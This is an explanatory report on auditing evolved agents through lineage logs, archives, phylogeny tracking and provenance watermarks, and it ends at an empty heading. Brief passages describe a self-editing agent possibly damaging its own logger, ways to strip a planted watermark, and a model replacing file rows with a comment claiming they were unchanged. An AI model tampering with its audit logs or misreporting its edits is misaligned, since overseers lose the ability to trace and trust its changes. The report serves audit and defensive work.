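# Auditing evolved agents through lineage records, archives and mutation histories

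## Evolved agents and what an audit of one asks

An evolved agent is a program, neural network or language-model scaffold produced by repeated variation and selection instead of direct design. People choose a starting point, a way to make altered copies and a way to score them. A computer then runs the cycle many times, without anyone deciding what each part of the result should be. An engineer who wrote a sorting routine can usually explain why it contains a particular loop, but an evolved agent has no designer who can explain its parts. An auditor who wants to know why a part is there has to work from the agent itself, its saved ancestors and whatever the run logged.

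### How evolution works as a search

*Phylotrack* (Dolson, Rodruigez-Papa and Moreno, 2024) lists heredity, variation and differential reproductive success as the three ingredients of evolution by natural selection. Software can supply all three. A run starts from one seed agent or a population of them. The software uses a rule to pick one or more parents, copies them and mutates the copies. A mutation here is any heritable change from parent to child, from one flipped instruction to a block of code rewritten by a language model. A procedure called the evaluator then scores each child, and the scores influence which agents become parents next. Because a child inherits most of its parent's traits, useful changes can accumulate over generations, as can useless ones that do little harm.

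Some searches keep a population of limited size, in which new agents replace older ones. Others keep an archive of earlier agents, which the search can choose as parents long after they first appeared. In both cases, an agent's fitness is its expected success in leaving descendants, which is different from the evaluator's score. A high score usually raises fitness, but the choice of parents may also depend on novelty, the number of children an agent already has, or chance.

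For agents built on language models, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, give the loop an exact form. They write an agent as $A = (M, H)$, where $M$ is a frozen model whose weights never change during the run and $H$ is the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around the model. The seed is $A_0 = (M, H_0)$. In generation $g$ the evolution algorithm $E$ proposes a set of new harnesses,

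$$C_g = E(H_{<g},\, Z_{<g},\, D_{\text{evo}};\, B_{\text{evo}}),$$

using the earlier harness versions $H_{<g}$, the evaluation evidence about them $Z_{<g}$, the tasks available during evolution $D_{\text{evo}}$ and a search budget $B_{\text{evo}}$. After the last generation $G$, a rule $Q$ picks the champion, the agent that the run finally delivers:

$$H_\star = Q\Big(\{H_0\} \cup \bigcup_{g=1}^{G} C_g\Big).$$

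The pool in that last formula includes the seed and every generation, so a champion can be much older than the newest agent in the run. In principle, it can even be the unchanged seed.

Wang and colleagues distinguish seven operators within a round. *Select* chooses a parent, *rollout* runs it on tasks and collects the traces, *analyze* diagnoses them, and *mutate* proposes a candidate. *Validate* optionally checks the proposal, *gate* decides on admission, and *record* archives the outcome. An auditor can use this list to identify where a trait could have been introduced or lost. If the champion lacks some obvious safeguard, an auditor can't tell from the champion alone whether no mutation ever proposed one, *gate* rejected it, or it entered the archive in an agent that *select* never picked.

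### Three kinds of evolved agent

Digital organisms are short programs that copy themselves, and Avida is a long-running platform for experiments on them. Each position in an Avida genome holds one of 26 possible instructions, according to *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015), and the genome includes the instructions that allocate space for a daughter, copy the genome into it and divide it off. Mutations are occasional errors in this copying. The organisms live on a grid with a fixed number of cells and compete for processor time. They can earn more of it by performing computations that the environment rewards, traits that *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016) calls a "digital metabolism". Nobody selects which organisms reproduce, and those that copy themselves sooner leave more daughters, so a program can collect rewards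 and still lose to a leaner one. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) describes such runs as experiments more than simulations because the information must be physically copied, line by line, from one place in memory to another.

A neuroevolved controller is a neural network that steers a real or simulated body and whose settings come from mutation and selection. In a two-wheeled robot with eight distance sensors, for example, the network passes the sensor readings through units that add up their weighted inputs, and outputs two motor speeds. The genome is a list of connection weights. In some methods it also lists the units and connections, so evolution can change the wiring. A mutation changes a weight slightly, or adds or removes a connection. The evaluator might let the robot drive for a minute and score the distance it covers without a collision. This single score covers the whole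 drive and doesn't show which connections contributed to it. The network also has no variable names or comments, so anyone reading it has to start from the numbers alone.

Coding agents with an evolving harness are the newest kind of evolved agent. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a system based on a language model that pursues software development objectives by acting in a development environment, where it inspects files, edits them and runs tests. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) outlines the progression from early harnesses built by hand to automated design, and then to agents that revise their own code. *HarnessCompass* (2026) sorts the parts of a harness into seven types. Tool implementations, middleware and sub-agent configurations execute code and control interactions, while the system prompt, tool descriptions, skills and memory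 give guidance. A mutation is an edit to any of these parts, written by a language model, often after it reads traces of the parent's failures. A repair to a user's program is not a mutation, because it leaves the agent unchanged for the next task.

The set-up determines how much of a coding agent evolution could have changed. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), the genome is an entire software package, including the layer that calls the language model. Wang and colleagues work with one harness whose inner source code can change and another, Codex, where only the outer layers can change (prompts, skills, configuration and external orchestration). The seed matters as much. *HarnessCompass* starts from a single shell command and a short system prompt, without middleware, skills or sub-agents, so the loop introduced every later component. With a richer seed, humans designed some of the champion's parts,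 and an auditor should identify those parts before looking for evolutionary explanations.

### Lineage, phylogeny and archive

A lineage is the chain of ancestors from the starting agent to one later agent. *Interpreting the Tape of Life* (Dolson, Lalejini and colleagues, 2020) treats a complete lineage as a step-by-step account of how a living organism evolved, in which every step is a replication with inherited variation. A phylogeny is the whole branching record of who descended from whom. Biologists mostly have to reconstruct phylogenies by comparing living species, with some help from fossils, but people who run artificial-life systems can usually measure them directly, as the International Society for Artificial Life notes in its guide to the subject. If the program logs every birth as it happens, no one has to infer the tree.

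Take an invented run of six agents, lettered in order of birth, with scores out of 100:

```
A   seed, scored 20
├── B   scored 17
│   ├── D   scored 26
│   │   └── F   scored 34, champion
│   └── E   would not start, no score
└── C   scored 29
```

The lineage of F is A, B, D, F. It holds these four agents and the three mutations between them, which is everything F inherited from this run. It omits C and E, so a reader of the lineage alone would not learn that another child of A reached 29, or that an attempt to build on B produced an agent that would not start. Because a lineage includes only the steps that led to the survivor, it makes the path look more certain than it was.

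The full phylogeny has all six agents and five parent-child links. At its simplest, it is a list of pairs of names, which shows that B had two children and C had none, but not what changed in the code. Scores, traits and genomes have to be attached to the names as notes. Many phylogenies are incomplete because long runs produce more births than people want to store. The *Phylotrack* software prunes extinct branches by default, though users can switch this off. If F is the only agent still alive when the run ends, pruning removes C and E and leaves A, B, D and F, the same four names as the lineage.

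An archive stores agents that somebody can run again. If this one admits only agents that start, it contains A, B, C, D and F, and an auditor can run a new test on C, which a list of names would not allow. E is missing, along with the mutation that broke it. An archive also needs to record parentage, or an auditor cannot tell which agents descended from which. Zhou and colleagues describe archives of coding agents that keep traces, evaluation records and lineage information with the executable code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents its archive of self-modifying coding agents as a traceable lineage that people can review.

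B scored below its parent, and a search that always bred from the current best agent would have continued from C and never reached D or F by this route. B is a stepping stone, meaning an earlier agent, often not a high scorer, from which a later success descends. As Zhou and colleagues note, keeping such an agent for further search is a separate decision from deploying it, so a weak or odd agent in an archive is no sign that anyone meant to use it. B and C also show that an agent's score may not match how many descendants it leaves, though only as an anecdote. Fitness is an expectation, and the number of children one agent had in one run is thin evidence for it.

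Every agent in this tree has a single parent. When an agent combines material from two or more parents, its ancestry branches, and a single chain leaves out some contributors. *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem among coding agents that adopt single functions from one another's programs. In such a system, a function in F might have come from an agent outside the path A, B, D, F.

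### Three questions about a trait

Suppose F contains a routine that cuts every command's output after 200 lines and adds a notice that it has done so. An auditor can ask what the routine does now, when and how it arose, and why selection kept it. What it does now may not explain how it arose or why it was kept.

Suppose the cutter first appeared in D. B's runs had often failed because a long file listing filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. D's runs survived such listings, D scored 26 against B's 17, and the evolutionary search continued from D. F's mutation then added a summariser, which shortens output of any length, and a rule that repeats a command with a narrower search whenever the cutter's notice appears. The summariser would protect F's context window without the cutter, so the cutter's only remaining effect is to trigger the narrower search.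 An auditor who removes the cutter from F and sees the searches go wrong has a sound finding about F, but it would be a mistake to infer that selection kept the cutter in D for the sake of those searches, because the rule that responds to the notice did not yet exist.

The account of D could be wrong too. If the same mutation had also rewritten D's system prompt, the new prompt might explain the whole gain, and the cutter would have spread only because it arrived in the same child. Biologists call this hitchhiking. The cutter's effect may also change over time, so it may have contributed nothing to D's gain and still have helped F become champion.

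This distinction has a long history in biology. Gould and Vrba observed in *Exaptation* (1982) that biologists had defined adaptation by two criteria: historical genesis, when natural selection built a feature for its present role, and current utility, when a feature improves fitness now, however it arose. Two decades earlier, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen had listed four questions about behaviour. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) gives their modern names as mechanism, ontogeny, phylogeny and adaptive significance. The first two concern how an organism works and develops, and the last two concern how it evolved. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1*, a summary of the machine-behaviour programme that Rahwan and colleagues set out in 2019, uses the same scheme to organise questions about how machines behave.

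Ontogeny and current utility fit an audit only loosely. Ontogeny is the development of an individual during its life. An agent that starts every task in the same state has little that corresponds to this, though an agent with lasting memory does have something like it. Current utility, or what a trait does now, becomes ambiguous once a run is over, because a champion in deployment no longer competes to leave descendants. Current utility then has to mean the trait's effect on the agent's behaviour, on the evaluator's tasks and on others.

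Each question calls for different evidence.

| Question | Records that bear on it | Interventions that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the trait do now? | The champion's code or network, and traces of its behaviour | Knockout: removing or disabling the part in the champion and measuring what changes |
| When and how did it arise? | The lineage, with saved ancestors; the text of each mutation | Running one fixed test on successive ancestors |
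| Why did selection keep it? | Scores and evaluator as they stood at the time; dead branches; archived rivals | Knockout in the ancestor where the trait arose; replay, meaning a restart of evolution from a saved earlier state |

The question of origin is the easiest to state exactly. *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems* defines an audit query as a target version, a function in it and a deterministic probe that returns 1 when the behaviour is present. The answer is the agent and version on the target's line of descent that introduced the behaviour. The probe dates the behaviour, but the code behind it may be older if it went unused until a later mutation invoked it, so an auditor may need to date the two separately.

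Preparation for an audit starts before the run, because an auditor can only test ancestors that were saved. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a log of artifacts, derivations, evaluations, selections, evidence links and interventions, from which a reviewer could retrieve the lineage of the best candidate or the effect of a human's intervention. With such records, an auditor can trace a trait to the step where it appeared, check the archive for what else was available then, and, if a language model made the edit, read what it wrote about it. Since a description of an edit doesn't prove its effect, the auditor next runs knockouts and, for a neural network, studies its units and connections. Replays then test whether the same ancestor would lead to the same trait again, which a single history can't show. The auditor asks last why selection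 kept the trait, because the answer draws on all the earlier evidence. It also requires distinguishing selection for a property from selection of whatever else its bearers happened to carry.

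## Deciding what to record while evolution runs

Whoever sets up a run decides what a later auditor can find out, usually before anyone knows which trait will need explaining. The decision is fairly easy for coding agents because there are so few of them that a run can keep everything. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), for example, ran two lineages of self-modifying coding agents for ten generations, producing twenty agents besides the seed. Digital organisms breed much faster. *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Dolson, 2024) reports around 200 million replications a day for common agent-based systems, and a long run at that rate has to discard most of its history as it goes.

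### What each field is for

| Field | What an auditor cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
| Parent-child links | Which earlier agents a trait could have come from, and at which step it appeared |
| Full genotype or source code of every agent | What a mutation changed, and how an ancestor behaves with or without a part |
| Score on each task | Which tasks a child gained or lost on |
| Evaluator version | Whether two scores are comparable |
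| Random seeds | Which parents, tasks or mutations came down to a chance draw |
| Prompts and model version | Whether people asked for the trait |
| Rejected candidates | How often the same kind of edit failed, and what else selection had to choose from |

In the invented run of six agents, the output cutter appeared in D, which scored 26 against 17 for its parent, B. The totals alone don't show which tasks produced the nine-point gain. If the task scores show that D gained on tasks with very long file listings, the cutter is a plausible cause, but if D gained on tasks with short outputs, the auditor should look at the rest of the mutation. The evaluator version also matters, because if someone repaired a faulty test between the two evaluations, B's score is stale and part of the gain may come from the repair.

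A recorded score also needs the number of tasks it was based on. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied GEPA, a published program that evolves an agent's prompt and tool code. Some of the proposed edits broke the tool file, which lowered the agent's success rate by about 13 percentage points. When GEPA based each decision on 3 games, it accepted 4 of 9 such edits and 36 of 87 that kept the file working, so it hardly filtered out the broken ones. With 10 games, it accepted none of 12 broken edits and 29 of 74 working ones. These samples are small, and the difference at 10 games is not statistically significant after correcting for the many tests in the study. Still, an "accepted" entry in the log is weak evidence that an edit gave an advantage if the decision was based on only three games.

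Prompts are easy to leave out of the record because they look like set-up. In *SelfSearch*, one lineage was instructed to improve how the agent changes its approach when the evidence contradicts its plan. In the run with GPT models, that lineage's first change was a procedure for revising plans and recovering from failure. An auditor who hadn't seen the prompt might credit the search with inventing something that people had requested. Yang and colleagues had also refined parts of the prompt over pilot searches by reading what the agents did, so some of what shaped these agents came before the seed.

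Seeds let an auditor repeat the random draws of an ordinary program on one machine. They are less useful when a language model writes the mutations, because a hosted model may later give a different reply to the same prompt. The log should therefore keep the model's reply as well as the request.

### Event-sourced logs

Event sourcing, an established pattern in software engineering, is one way to hold these fields together. The system keeps an append-only list of everything that happened and computes its current state from that list. For an evolving coding agent, the events might include the choice of a parent, a prompt, the model's reply, a change to a file, a score and a rejection. To recover the agent as it stood after event 500, the software starts from the seed and applies the first 500 events. To roll back a bad edit, it stops just before that edit. It then appends the rollback to the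 list as a new event, so the abandoned edit stays readable.

Replaying an agent's log reuses the recorded model replies, so it reproduces the same history by construction, whereas restarting evolution from a saved ancestor queries the model again and may produce a different one. Rollback restores the agent's files but cannot undo messages the agent has already sent. A May 2026 paper on event-sourced agents also claims a benefit for self-improvement, but does not evaluate the claim.

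An agent that can edit all of its own code could damage its logger, perhaps by accident. *SelfSearch* avoids this with a fixed runtime, outside the editable code, that records the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. Later agents can read these records but not change them.

### Complete tracking and pruning

The simplest tracker adds one record and one parent link at every birth and never deletes anything. Each birth takes a constant amount of work, but the memory needed is

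$$\sum_{t=0}^{G} N_t,$$

where $N_t$ is the number of agents born at time step $t$ and $G$ is the number of steps. Long runs outgrow this quickly, so most trackers prune extinct branches.

Lineage-tracking software can use reference counting to delete the records of extinct lineages. Each record notes whether the agent is still in the population and how many of its children's lineages still have living members. When an agent leaves the population and its count is zero, the software deletes its record and subtracts one from the parent's count. If the parent is also gone and its count is now zero, the software deletes the parent's record too, and continues up the tree until it reaches an agent that is alive or has living descendants. A single death can set off a long chain of deletions, but the software deletes each record only once, so the average computing time per death stays constant.

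The pruned tree is usually small. Living agents tend to share a fairly recent common ancestor, so the tree is typically one long stem that ends in recent branches. Moreno and colleagues show that its expected size grows with the population size plus the number of generations, and they note that software can also discard the stem to save more memory. That would be a poor choice for an audit, because the stem is the part of the champion's lineage that every survivor shares. They also expect selection to shrink the tree further, because a successful lineage displaces its rivals sooner. A pruned log therefore usually retains less about the alternatives when selection is stronger.

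Dolson and colleagues built this procedure into Phylotrack. The user's program reports each birth, with the parent's identifier and the child's traits, and each death. In their test, tracking 100,000 agents for about 40 generations used a peak of 296 MiB of memory, and the program handled about 67,000 births a second. The test had no selection, which makes memory use higher than in most real runs. But each genome was a single number, and full source code would need far more memory.

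Phylotrack also lets users choose whether each unit it records is an individual, a genotype or a class of agents with the same observable traits. A child that matches its parent on the chosen traits gets the parent's identifier. If units are defined by observable behaviour, a mutation that has no immediate effect on behaviour creates no new entry, even if a later trait depends on it. Individuals or full genotypes are therefore safer units for tracing the origins of traits.

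Pruning preserves the ancestry of the survivors but can distort the record of how often something worked. Moreno and colleagues' claim that pruning introduces no uncertainty into later analyses therefore holds for ancestry but not for success rates. Suppose a parent has ten children, and in each of them a language model has added a rule that retries failed commands. Nine children leave the population without descendants and one survives. As the nine are deleted, the parent's count falls from ten to one. The pruned log then shows one success in one attempt, while the full log shows one in ten.

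Ten attempts are few, so a 95% interval around that one in ten runs from roughly 2% to 40%. But an auditor with the pruned log would not know there was a rate to estimate, because nothing in it marks the nine deleted records. The same gap affects any claim that a type of edit "tends to help" when the evidence is a list of surviving edits. A run too large to keep its extinct branches could at least keep a tally of births and survivors for each type of edit. The tally has to be stored outside the tree, or the software will delete part of it along with the branches.

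### Inferring ancestry from inherited marks

Pruning is harder when a population is spread over thousands of processors. A branch that has died out on one processor may have living descendants on another, so processors have to report extinctions to each other before they can safely delete a record. Lost data does even more harm, since one failed message can disconnect large parts of the tree and leave no way to tell how they were related.

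Moreno, Dolson and Ofria, in *Hereditary Stratigraphy*, proposed to do without the central log. Each agent carries a row of random marks in its genome. They have no effect on its behaviour. At every birth the child copies its parent's row and the software appends one new mark, whose position gives its date. Here are two invented agents, with letters for marks:

```
generation   0   1   2   3   4   5
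agent X      k   r   b   m   t   c
agent Y      k   r   b   q   d   c
```

The rows agree up to generation 2 and differ at generation 3, so the last common ancestor of X and Y lived in generation 2. The match at generation 5 is a coincidence, since the two lines drew those marks separately after they split. To reconstruct a whole tree, the software adds the agents one at a time. For each agent, it follows an existing path while the marks match and starts a new branch at the first mismatch.

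Rows that grow by one mark per generation would soon fill the memory, so the software deletes some of the marks. Without the marks of generation 2, X and Y still match at generation 1 and differ at generation 3, and their common ancestor could have lived in generation 1 or 2. The rule for deleting marks sets the trade between memory and precision:

- Keeping every hundredth mark, say, gives the same precision throughout, but memory grows in step with the run.
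- Keeping a limited number of marks, spread evenly, caps the memory, but the gaps widen as the run gets longer.
- Keeping recent marks densely and old ones sparsely makes memory grow with the logarithm of the number of generations, and the error stays proportional to how long ago the common ancestor lived.

With the last rule and a guaranteed error of at most 10%, an agent needs 41 marks after a thousand generations, 85 after a million and 177 after a trillion. For an error of at most 1%, it needs 396 after a trillion. This rule is least precise for early splits.

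The size of each mark also matters. Two independent one-bit marks match by accident half the time, one-byte marks once in 256, and 64-bit marks almost never. A false match makes two agents look more closely related than they are. Small marks still did better in most of the tests because more of them fit into the same space. One-bit marks beat 64-bit marks in 20 conditions, tied in 7 and lost in 3. In simulations on known trees, Moreno and colleagues recovered between 47.75% and 85.70% of the information in the true tree with 64 bits per agent, and between 51.13% and 83.53% with 4,096 bits, so the shape of the tree and the choice of settings mattered a good deal as well as the memory.

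Later work applied the method to the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a single chip with more than 800,000 processors. In *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution*, Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues (2025) reconstructed two trees of a billion genomes each, in 2.6 and 2.9 hours. The largest earlier reconstructions of this kind had 10,000 genomes. The billion genomes in each tree came from a simulation with 954 trillion replications and no complete log, so nobody can check the trees against the true ancestry. Singhvi and colleagues instead measured accuracy in much smaller runs, with 100 agents over 500 generations, by checking whether the reconstructed and true trees agreed on which two agents in a group of three were more closely related. The average error was about 37% with 8 one-bit marks and about 2% with 64, but neither figure measures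 the error of the billion-genome trees.

*Trust, but Verify* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues, 2026) describes runs with 226.1 million agents over 5 million generations. The team kept 1.1 billion genomes, about 0.0001% of all the agents that lived. A hardware fault later began to corrupt data leaving one part of the chip, damaging 0.03% of the extracted genomes. The team could exclude the bad data and kept using the chip for two more months. With a central log, the same fault might have lost the links between whole branches.

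The reconstructed lineages also revealed a problem in the run. Many lineages travelled from the bottom of the chip to the top because agents migrated slightly more often in that direction. With no selection, they should have wandered at random. An auditor who knew only the final population could have mistaken the result for an advantage in the lineages that spread. The sample cannot show what happened to one parent's ten children, because it includes only one genome in a million and most of them leave no trace. A second run from the same seeds might not repeat the first, because agents moved between processors without a fixed timetable.

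### When ancestry is not a tree

All these methods assume that each agent has a single parent. Crossover builds a child from two parents' genomes, so the record has to be a network that can link a child to several parents. A complete log can store these links fairly easily. Phylotrack cannot yet store them for whole agents, but it can track each gene separately, because a single gene still comes from one parent. For coding agents, the equivalent would be a separate history for each tool or function.

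Language models add a less visible kind of mixed ancestry, in which one agent's experience shapes another agent's code. *Mendel Gödel Machine* does this with an operation called cross-lineage hybridization. The search finds two agents from different lineages that have tried the same task $\tau$, and edits a failing one, $a_t$, with the other, $a_r$, as a reference:

$$a' \leftarrow \Phi_{\text{CH}}(a_t, E_{\text{CH}}), \qquad E_{\text{CH}} = \{(\varphi(a_t,\tau), r(a_t,\tau)),\ (\varphi(a_r,\tau), r(a_r,\tau))\}.$$

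Here $\varphi$ is the record of an agent's attempt and $r$ is 1 if it solved the task and 0 if it failed. The model reads both attempts and adapts what seems useful to the code of $a_t$, without passing source files between the two agents. The search attaches the child $a'$ to the lineage of $a_t$ alone, so the tree doesn't show whether $a_r$ inspired the new trait. If the agent that the search picks as parent solved the shared task, its failing partner receives the edit and the picked agent serves only as the reference. An adequate log would name the agent picked, the agent edited, the reference and the task.

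In *SelfSearch*, whole tools moved between lineages this way. Both lineages could read the previous generation's records, which included the code changes. In generation 6 of the GPT run, one lineage added a text search with limited output, and the other added a reader for long records. In generation 7, each adopted the other's tool, and one agent used its new reader to find the search tool's code and tests before copying them. Anyone who followed only that agent's line of descent would wrongly conclude that it invented the search tool in generation 7. In the DeepSeek run, one lineage shortened long search results in a way that could hide the matching text. The other lineage read about this and fixed it in its own version, and a generation later the first lineage copied the fix.

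Discarded agents can still influence later ones. Before the first generation, Yang and colleagues had the seed agent modify itself once under each of two instructions. They discarded both edited agents but kept the records of how the edits were made, which both lineages then read. The discarded agents may therefore have influenced every agent in the archive, even though none of those agents descends from them.

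A practical answer is to log two kinds of link. An inheritance link connects a child agent to the agent whose code it started with, and evidence links connect the child to every record the editing model could read. Many of those records will have made no difference, so the evidence links give an auditor only a list of possible influences.

### Finding descent when no log exists

Sometimes an auditor has no log. Li and colleagues consider a company whose harness leaks. A competitor runs the harness through a published evolution program and sells the resulting agent. The company can use the agent as a customer but cannot see its code, so it must show from behaviour alone that the agent descends from the leaked harness.

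One solution is to place a secret mark in the harness beforehand. The test used ALFWorld, a set of text games in which an agent looks for household objects, and the harness contained a table of likely places for 61 types of object. Where places were about equally likely, a secret key decided their order. The customer checks whether the agent's search order fits the owner's key better than 199 other keys. The table as a whole raised the agent's success from 83.6% to 88.2%, so selection favors keeping it. The order of the similarly likely places had no measurable effect on success.

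Li and colleagues tested 76 copies whose table file had gone through at least one accepted rewrite, and detected the key in 62. Most of the variation came from the model that wrote the edits:

| Evolution program | Model that wrote the edits | Copies with the key detected |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Qwen3.6 | 34 of 35 |
| GEPA | Llama-3.3-70B | 7 of 7 |
| GEPA | gpt-6-luna | 6 of 8 |
| GEPA | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 6 |
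| ShinkaEvolve | Qwen3.6 | 15 of 20 |

The zero occurred because gpt-oss-120b, when rewriting the file, copied a few rows and replaced the rest with a comment saying they were unchanged. GEPA saved this reply as the new file, so the table was lost. When the same model wrote small patches instead of whole files, it nearly always kept the table.

Two marks from earlier work did worse under GEPA. KGW, a statistical watermark in the wording of the prompt, survived in none of 12 copies. AgentMark survived in 5 of 12 as released and in 9 of 12 when its code was in a single file, so part of its failure came from how it was packaged.

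If nobody planted a mark, an auditor can still compare behaviour directly, but this identifies fewer altered copies. When the comparison was strict enough to flag none of the harnesses that other people might have built from the same public data, it identified 78 of 127 altered copies. Checking for a planted mark with its key identified 112.

These rates apply to a competitor who doesn't know about the mark. A competitor who knows about it can reshuffle the near-ties with no measurable loss, and a simple request for more general code removed the key in 75–100% of Qwen3.6's rewrites. The positive results also come from a single environment, and detection fell from 34 of 36 copies after one accepted rewrite to 28 of 40 after two or more, which is discouraging for long lineages. The key also carries no dates, unlike the marks in hereditary stratigraphy, so a match gives the auditor evidence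 that the copy descends from the marked harness, but not when the two diverged or what changed in between.

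## Tracing a trait back along its line of descent

When a run has saved every ancestor of its champion, an auditor can find where a trait came from by testing those ancestors one at a time:

1. Choose a trait and describe it narrowly enough that two people would agree on whether an agent has it.
2. Write a test that gives each agent a clear pass or fail.
3. Run the test on every ancestor from the seed to the champion.
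4. Find the first bearer, which is the earliest ancestor that passes.
5. Compare the first bearer with its parent and list every difference between them.
6. Classify each mutation on the lineage, before and after the first bearer, as beneficial, neutral or harmful at the time it arose.

Testing every ancestor can be expensive. It is tempting to test the middle one and then search only the half in which the trait seems to have appeared, but this works only if the trait never disappears. In the invented lineage below, a digital organism earns a reward for computing the logical function NOT:

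```
generation   0    1    2    3    4    5    6    7
genotype     a    b    b    c    c    d    e    e
function     -    NOT  NOT  -    -    -    NOT  NOT
fitness      1    2    2    1    1    1    2    2
```

The first agent that could perform NOT lived in generation 1. Its descendants lost the function in generation 3, and another mutation restored it in generation 6. The shortcut would test generation 3, find no NOT, search only the later generations and return generation 6. An auditor needs to know about both generation 1 and generation 6, because the later mutation may have repaired a mechanism that first appeared in generation 1.

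To classify a mutation, the auditor compares the child's fitness with its parent's under the conditions in which they lived. Here the changes from a to b and from d to e were beneficial, the change from b to c was harmful, and the change from c to d was neutral. Small effects are hard to classify when the evaluator is noisy. If a coding agent passes about half of 100 tasks, its score has a standard error of five points, so a mutation that lowers the score by one or two points will look neutral.

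### The origin of EQU in Avida

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) traced a complex trait through all its ancestors in Avida. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a hand-written organism, enough to fill the grid. Its genome had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the organism and 35 did nothing. Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into a different one, and each copied genome had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. At the starting length, this averaged 0.225 mutations per birth. Each run lasted about 15,900 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction.

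The ancestor could copy itself but could not perform any logic. Organisms could read in strings of 32 bits and write one out, and they ran faster if the output was the correct result of one of nine logic functions. One wrong bit meant no reward, and repeating a function earned nothing more. The instruction set has only one logical operation, nand, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. An organism has to build every other function from nands, and the reward doubles with each nand that a function needs at minimum:

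| Fewest nands needed | Functions | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT, NAND | 2 |
| 2 | AND, OR_N (A or not B) | 4 |
| 3 | OR, AND_N (A and not B) | 8 |
| 4 | NOR, XOR | 16 |
| 5 | EQU | 32 |

EQU, short for "equals", gives 1 wherever the two inputs agree. One way to build it from five nands is:

```
p = nand(A, B)     NAND
q = nand(A, p)     OR_N
r = nand(B, p)     OR_N
s = nand(q, r)     XOR
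t = nand(s, s)     EQU
```

Every line before the last computes a function that earns a reward by itself. Evolved programs can take other routes, and they also need instructions that move values around. The shortest EQU program the team could write by hand had 19 instructions.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In one of these, the team traced the lineage from the ancestor to the most abundant genotype at the end of the run. The lineage spanned many thousands of generations and included 344 steps, where a step is a birth in which the child differed genetically from its parent. EQU first appeared at step 111.

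An organism's fitness in this environment has an exact form, so the team could classify every step:

$$w = \frac{L}{c} \times \prod_i r_i,$$

where $L$ is the genome's length, $c$ is the number of instructions the organism executes in its life cycle, and the $r_i$ are the rewards for the functions it performs.

| Steps | Beneficial | Neutral | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 111 | 45 | 48 | 18 |
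| 112 to 344 | 62 | 132 | 39 |

About 41% of the steps up to EQU were beneficial, though most mutations in Avida are harmful or neutral. The share is high because the lineage includes only genotypes whose descendants survived. Only 13 of the 45 beneficial steps added a logic function that the parent lacked, and six of those 13 gave up a simpler function for a more complex one. The other 32 beneficial steps raised fitness without adding a function.

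The harmful steps were less expected. Fifteen of the 18 reduced fitness by less than 3%, so they might have spread by hitchhiking with beneficial mutations that followed soon after. Two reduced it by more than 50%. One of these disrupted copying, and the next mutation on the lineage, far away in the genome, cancelled the damage. The other came at step 110 and disabled NAND, a loss that by itself halves an organism's speed. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genotype, yet the next step on the lineage produced EQU.

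To test whether EQU depended on the step-110 mutation or had merely followed it by chance, the team undid that mutation in the first organism with EQU. EQU disappeared, so the mutation was harmful when it arose but necessary one step later. Five of the 23 populations had a harmful mutation immediately before EQU, and undoing it removed EQU in three of them.

Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, found the harmful steps less surprising. Chance alone will carry some mildly harmful mutations along in a population of 3,600. For the costly ones, they give a rough estimate. A mutation that arises at rate $\mu_1$ and lowers fitness by a fraction $s$ lasts about $1/s$ generations, and its partner, which arises at rate $\mu_2$, has to appear within that time. Such pairs therefore accumulate at a rate of about

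$$\frac{\mu_1 \mu_2}{s}.$$

A mutation that halves an organism's fitness lasts about two generations, while one that reduces it by 3% lasts about 33. In these runs, a given replacement at a given position happened in about one copy in 10,000. By this formula, a specific pair of mutations whose first member halves fitness would appear roughly once per run. If mutations were a hundred times rarer, the pair would appear once in about 10,000 runs, which is why Barton and Zuidema doubt that such pairs matter much in most living organisms. They can matter in Avida, where Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*, found that populations reached lower fitness when harmful mutations were disallowed. The same pattern may be hidden in the lineages of coding agents, because a language model often changes several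 things in one edit. A harmful change and the change that makes it useful can then be recorded as a single step, with no less-fit ancestor between them.

To learn which instructions EQU depended on, Lenski and colleagues took the first organism that could perform it and replaced each of its 60 instructions in turn with one that does nothing. EQU disappeared in 35 cases. Eight of the 35 instructions came from the hand-written ancestor. Mutations had introduced the other 27, and 26 of those were in place before step 111. The simpler functions also relied on 22 of the 35. The same knockouts in the parent could have shown what its instructions did for those simpler functions, but nothing about EQU, because the parent could not perform it.

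The team repeated the knockouts on the first organism with the trait in each of the 23 populations and found between 17 and 43 necessary instructions, with a median of 28. The lowest count is below the 19 instructions of the hand-written program because that organism had some duplicate code, so removing one copy at a time did no damage. These counts are therefore minimum estimates.

The parents of the first organisms to perform EQU could already perform between four and eight of the simpler functions. This suggests that the simpler functions helped EQU to evolve, but a lineage alone cannot show what would have happened without them. Lenski and colleagues therefore ran ten populations in each of 36 environments, each of which withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once in every environment and in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34%, compared with 46%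 when all nine functions earned rewards. That difference could be chance ($p = 0.08$). When only EQU earned a reward, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though they produced more genotypes on average than the populations with all nine rewards (21.5 million against 12.2 million). So EQU evolved only when some simpler functions were rewarded, but no particular one or pair of them was necessary.

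### Measuring lineages and trees

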